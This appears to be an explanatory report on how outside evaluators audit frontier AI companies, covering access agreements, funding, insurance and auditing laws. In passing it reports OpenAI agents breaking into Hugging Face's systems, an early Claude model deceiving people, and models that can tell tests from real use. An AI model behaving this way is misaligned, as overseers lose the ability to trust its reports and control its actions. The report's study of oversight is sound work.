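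METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. For a review published in October 2025, METR asked for more evidence, and both the company's report and the review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR judged that a newer report's section on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

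### The pledges of September

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let a small team from METR and Redwood Research examine its records. The team had six days on site, over three visits. There was so much material that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than human researchers.

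Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September that called for slower development of advanced models. He also pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise to expand outside evaluation. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and so can study how a model was trained and how staff responded when something went wrong.

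On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to CNBC (2026), President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The companies could still decide which evaluators to admit, what to show them and who would pay.

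### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

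According to Balesni, OpenAI said in the exit call that it no longer trusted an employee who spoke so much to outside safety groups. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

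OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in an open letter, but did not say what the breach was. In the statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it was completing its contracts with outside evaluators.

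Neither account can be verified from what the two sides have published. A company that opens its records to outsiders needs rules about who may share what, and OpenAI later signed with METR. But the dismissals could damage outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right about the facts, because evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff, and Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

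### The fight over publication

The companies were meanwhile negotiating with evaluators in private. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

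Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to have confidential information removed. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a company's most valuable secrets may also be the best evidence of how dangerous its models are.

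On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced three tiers of access the next day. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can make some redactions. The top tier, which only METR has, adds access close to that of an employee.

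### METR's report of 5 November

METR staff had already spent August to October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said this project was separate from the new embedded arrangement and began well before it. The project is nonetheless the fullest example so far of what evaluators can produce with deep access.

METR saw scores for unreleased models, spending on training, internal surveys and measures of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become. It also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between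 March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and tell readers that they rested partly on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

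In its statement on the redactions, METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about it, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, from uncutnews.ch, reproduces the statement in German.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The post said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. This is a better excuse for secrecy than most manufacturers have had, since a crash-test film doesn't teach anybody to build a more dangerous car. But Anthropic could use the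 same excuse for almost any evidence about its research, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check that without giving anything to a competitor.

The report was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have welcomed the conclusion that its research had doubled in speed. Its willingness to let that conclusion be published is therefore only modest evidence that it would allow a purely damaging one.

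### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access and resources that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's October proposal.

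Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than evaluation. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down.

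The published terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are detailed enough to compare. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the OpenAI terms come from Mowshowitz and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
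|---|---|---|
| People | Six, with company laptops and office space | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property |
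| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redaction right | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to, and restricts the use of what they say |

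The largest difference is that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can verify it in the logs. If it can't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

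Anthropic's list of forbidden subjects is more specific than OpenAI's reasons for withholding information, so outsiders can more easily tell whether Anthropic is following it. However, Anthropic's better terms currently apply to only one evaluator, and SecureBio still needs permission to publish. Altman had endorsed employee-like access in September, and both Mowshowitz and Mother Jones concluded that OpenAI's agreements fell short of it. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily.

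### Money and social ties

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It says its money comes from foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024. This funding should protect it from the pressure that distorted Gujarat's pollution audits.

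But AI companies do give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense, and they control its access to unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Underwriters Laboratories had about 3,000 clients in 1937, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If one of them shut METR out, METR would lose a large part of what it exists to study, and its $71 million would not buy a replacement.

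Evaluators and AI company staff also have close social ties. METR rents space in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. METR says it has a policy for such conflicts and discloses the ones it cannot avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A rule against all such ties might leave too few competent evaluators, because the field has only a few dozen organisations.

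Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays for the work. Accenture and Anthropic had already run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products to other firms. Accenture could therefore lose far more than the evaluation fee if Faculty's findings embarrassed Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

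Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. A pooled fund would end the direct payment, as the central fund did in Gujarat, but it would not affect Accenture's sales partnership.

### Are these evaluators a real check?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks the companies hold "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He believes only a law requiring outside evaluation and specifying its extent would change this. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what evaluators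 examine. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

METR concedes much of this. It has told readers not to mistake its reports for robust oversight, and it regards the pilots as a way to work out better methods and terms. It can point to some progress. The GPT-5.6 Sol report in June required OpenAI's approval, but in October Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. The companies mainly reply that they are volunteering unusual access and have to protect secrets that would help their competitors.

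METR has also published unwelcome findings. In May it rejected the reasoning in part of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic still gave it better access five months later. This makes it unlikely that METR can only say favorable things about the companies that admit it. But one published criticism that did Anthropic little harm doesn't show what would happen if METR said that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release.

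Evaluators' findings have led to some changes. Anthropic revised its 2025 risk report during METR's review. In a three-week pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it fixed them, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

The effect of METR's November report is less certain. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, judging by the report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold that its own safety policy set for dramatic acceleration. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have hastened the admission, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway, since McCandlish had already promised a statement on the subject.

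An evaluator has advised against a release at least once. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people unusually often, and recommended that Anthropic not release it, even for internal use. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, which it said had largely corrected the problem. It also said it had already found the underlying flaw in its own tests, so Apollo's warning may have confirmed Anthropic's decision rather than changed it. No outside evaluator is known to have stopped an AI company from releasing a finished model it wanted to release.

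## Proposals to put insurers, buyers and the law behind AI evaluators

An AI company can stop giving access to an evaluator it dislikes. A maker of electric irons in the 1930s could not drop Underwriters Laboratories (UL) so easily, because insurers, shops and city inspectors all looked for its label. Several proposals would give AI evaluators similar backing. Insurers, buyers and lawmakers first need to know what an evaluation covers and how much they can rely on it.

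### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not just one model. An audit of one model may be right about the chatbot on sale but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. It may also go out of date when the company adds a tool or loosens a filter. And a company can protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal, which would let a thief run it without any safeguards.

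They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training records; use of computing power; past incidents; staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
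| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, with authority to look into any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

At level 2, auditors also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they received is the one customers use. That check would have caught the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI generally and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. METR's current access to Anthropic seems closest to level 2, although it excludes the design of the models.

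Audits at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. TÜV Rheinland's visits to the breast-implant maker PIP had the same weakness. A level 1 certificate could therefore mislead a buyer who doesn't know what the number means.

Much of the plan comes from older industries. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and companies let potential buyers and security testers read confidential documents under strict agreements. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

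The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and an insurance start-up, all of which could gain work if such audits became normal. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but the people who would have to pay for the audits had less say in it.

### Insurers

An insurer could refuse to cover an AI company without an audit, as Hartford refused to cover uninspected boilers, or charge less if the audit goes well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, is trying this with AI agents that businesses use for work such as customer service. Under its standard, AIUC-1, an auditor checks the AI company's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. The tests are repeated at least every quarter. A company that passes can buy insurance against the agent's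 mistakes. The voice-software firm ElevenLabs announced such a policy in early 2026.

AIUC's incentives resemble early UL's only if it loses money when a certified agent causes harm. If other insurers bear the losses and AIUC earns fees, it has the same reason to certify more clients as other certifiers paid by fees.

A few older insurers also use test results. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance against AI underperformance since 2018 and examines a model's performance before setting a price. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering a similar policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the policy began but only 85% later, the policy might pay for the resulting losses.

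Other insurers have moved to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that uses them denies AI cover even to careful companies, so those companies gain nothing from being tested. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and to require AI companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

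Insurers use test results to price coverage for some AI products, but those products do narrow tasks and their failures are easy to count. No insurer is known to base a leading AI developer's premium on the findings of an evaluator such as METR. Insurers have little history of losses to work from, and one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

### Buyers and UL 3115

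Governments and large firms could refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator had examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend such conditions, especially for health care and defence. The Australian government set a similar condition, based on crash ratings, for cars in its own fleet.

OpenAI's blueprint for national AI rules includes a similar condition for federal purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that this condition and the blueprint's audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The American government has shown it is willing to set terms for AI purchases, but a July 2025 order concerned political neutrality. It told agencies to avoid "woke" models and did not require an outside safety test.

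Private buyers have trouble even choosing an evaluator. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI says clients can't tell which firms are competent. Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluator Humane Intelligence says she has to help every client define what a good result is. A test designed this way may be useful for one insurer's claims software, but a buyer can't use it to compare two suppliers.

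UL Solutions offers buyers a more familiar sign, a certificate under UL 3115, which sets requirements for AI-based products, including privacy, fairness, security and human oversight. The company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains in its *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that a certificate applies to one version of a product and one use, and that the product must be recertified as it changes.

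Slone also says that the company currently does this work entirely by reviewing documents that the customer submits. This is hard to reconcile with Slone's statement elsewhere in the same interview that UL Solutions tests how a system responds under different conditions. UL built its reputation on tests in which engineers dropped safes onto bricks and set fire to doors. A buyer who recognises the name may assume that someone has run equivalent tests on the AI.

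### What the law requires

Reports on AI auditing laws often contradict each other, partly because legislators changed the bills late and partly because some of the rules are voluntary. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rule | Must a company get an outside check? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, if it develops frontier models and had revenue above $500 million | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
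| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Signed; criteria for auditors due by 2028, registry by 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | In use since 2025 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Yes for large developers, if it passes | In the House; sponsors are rewriting it |

Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

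*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. Several leading companies have already weakened their promises to pause development, and the audit gives them no reason to restore those promises. It does make ignoring a published promise riskier.

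California's SB 813 is weaker than its publicity suggests. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first such law in the nation, but Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier. On 24 August, legislators removed a proposed state commission and the safety standards it would have written, though some summaries still describe them. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the removal.

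The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". It explicitly does not require AI developers to hire one. The company under assessment may pay the verifier, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some reason to volunteer.

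The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From January 2029, nobody may sell the AI audits the law covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from joining the client for a year after the audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but does not require outside testers. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company must also give outside researchers free access to the model and not retaliate against those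 who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies may refuse, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must have outside tests unless they cannot find an evaluator. This exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

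The most ambitious proposal is a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its central idea is a federal system for licensing private verifiers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that already included this system.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of check. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, as in Illinois. One that has spent $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the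 company could not withhold an unwelcome report or negotiate over it first.

If the verifier found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or even its use inside the company. No AI evaluator has had the backing of an official with this much power to block a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings.

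Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the idea of licensed verifiers to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government sets the goals and private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom (2026) has promoted the model in several states and argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. It also sponsored SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

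Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. They too were private firms recognised by the government and chosen and paid by the companies they judged, and competition did not keep them strict. To guard against this, the bill puts a verifier's licence at risk if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. That is a much more direct threat than rating agencies faced, but it may also encourage verifiers to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

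Verifiers would also have to apply a vague test. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh possible new medicines against a small chance of mass death, and no experiment can show how much each should count.

OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a June essay quoted by the California committee. He compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted the government to block any model that failed tests by a qualified third party.

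The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records nothing after that. The original text would have overridden state laws such as the one in Illinois. In November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still act faster.

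### Money that companies do not direct

Most of these laws leave the company to choose and pay its own auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund instead. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spends $20 billion a year would give $10 million. An independent non-profit would use the money to select and pay assessors, who would rotate between companies.

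This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, but a fund that paid AI assessors well without re-checking their work would copy only part of that experiment.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. The companies would then influence its design, and any of them could stop contributing after a bad report. A compulsory levy would solve the second problem. American companies already pay one to support the accounting oversight board, although they still choose their own auditors. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced would create a levy to pay for AI audits.

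### How well do the older arrangements fit?

A toaster generally behaves the same way from one day to the next, as Fathom points out, but an AI company may alter a model several times in a month. UL handled a milder version of this problem with follow-up inspections at factories. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest automatic checks on the model in use, a new review after any major change, and findings that expire once their assumptions no longer hold. Software can run the automatic checks every hour, which no factory inspector could do, but it will still miss changes in behaviour that nobody thought to check for.

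Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were being tested, and road trials exposed them. The equivalent check for AI is to study what models do in real use, but the company holds those records. Detection is also harder with AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated, so researchers could later find it in the code. A model can learn to tell a test from real work without anyone intending it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find this by examining the model's inner workings.

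Products and their manufacture have long harmed people who did not buy them, such as pedestrians and people living near Gujarat's factories. In both cases, improvement required something other than buyers' preferences. A hospital buying an AI system may insist on accurate diagnoses, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the system would help a stranger make a weapon. Purchasing conditions will probably do least to reduce the dangers that evaluators worry about most, unless governments are the buyers.

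The size of the possible losses is the biggest obstacle for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for up to $300 million, and a better test would cut the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The test would save the public $150 million a year on average, but the insurer only $150,000. If the test cost $1 million, the insurer would not ask for it.

Operators of American nuclear plants share the financial risk of accidents. Under a 1957 law, each plant must carry private insurance, and since the 1970s the operators of all reactors have had to contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether its competitors are safe. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up a body to inspect one another's plants,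 and their mutual insurer has used that body's ratings in setting premiums. AI companies could do the same, but there are only a few of them to share a loss, and no fund could compensate for the worst outcomes that some researchers fear.

Product testers have got past uncooperative manufacturers by buying the product, as Consumer Reports does, or by relying on someone who could punish a refusal, such as a boiler insurer. Nobody can buy an unreleased AI model, so only the second method is available. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, including refusing a verifier access. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI might consider the fine affordable but would find a suspension order harder to ignore.

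### Who has to prove what

Some critics think better evaluation would make matters worse. The essay *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side by letting companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. It argues that because many leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to show that their research is safe before they continue. Britain's AI Security Institute itself says that its tests cannot establish that a system is safe.

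The essay also argues that evaluations have little use without laws that require action on a bad result, and that they draw money and talent away from campaigning for such laws. Meanwhile, companies can point to their evaluators as evidence that they act responsibly.

Readers of the essay replied that some laws do exist and that evaluators helped bring them about. A legislature can also require outside tests more easily if competent testers are already at work. One reader compared AI to medicines, which American companies could once sell without proving anything. That changed in stages. A 1938 law let companies sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time, and companies did not need the agency's approval until 1962.

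The medicines example supports both sides. Drug trials are tests, so testing is compatible with a burden of proof on the maker. But testing alone did not put the burden there, and Congress acted only after the thalidomide disaster. The FRONTIER Act would shift part of the burden to AI developers. A very large developer would need a verifier to examine its precautions, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify any order to stop a model. Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies the opposite default, under which a model can't be released until it passes.

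The critics' argument about incentives is stronger than their argument about the value of testing. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill may well hesitate to call for a ban. But a government that wanted to ban dangerous models would still need someone to identify them, unless it banned all advanced development.

### When a test is called a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to AI evaluations gaining authority by resembling technical standards. They describe a standard as a technical procedure that experts in the subject have agreed on, usually through a recognised body. AI evaluations look technical but often lack the agreement and the relevant experts. An AI developer may write a test of fairness or medical skill, score well on it and present the score to lawmakers as if a profession had approved the test.

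They give the example of GPT-4, which passed the American bar exam. The exam is a respected standard for people, but it leaves out much of what lawyers do. They also note that the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, while making evaluations central to its work. In their view, such language moves decisions away from regulators and specialists in fields such as civil rights, and towards AI experts whom nobody chose to make them.

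One reply is that established standards were never as neutral as this contrast suggests. Insurers governed UL while its engineers wrote safety standards, and some manufacturers fought those standards. Abdu and Jacobs accept that standards and evaluations have long been entangled. A test can also be valuable before any profession has agreed on it. When Consumer Reports found that a Lexus slid sideways, Toyota could check the result by repeating the manoeuvre, so the test did not need a committee's approval.

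That defence works better for faults that anyone can reproduce than for a judgement that a company's precautions are "adequate", which licensed verifiers would have to make and courts might later hear about. For those judgements, it matters who wrote the criteria and whether people outside the industry had a say. California's law requires its working groups to include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing companies, and it makes the state announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any product. UL Solutions is similarly careful to call UL 3115 an "outline of investigation" that may become a standard, though few people who see the UL name on a certificate will know how an outline differs from a standard.
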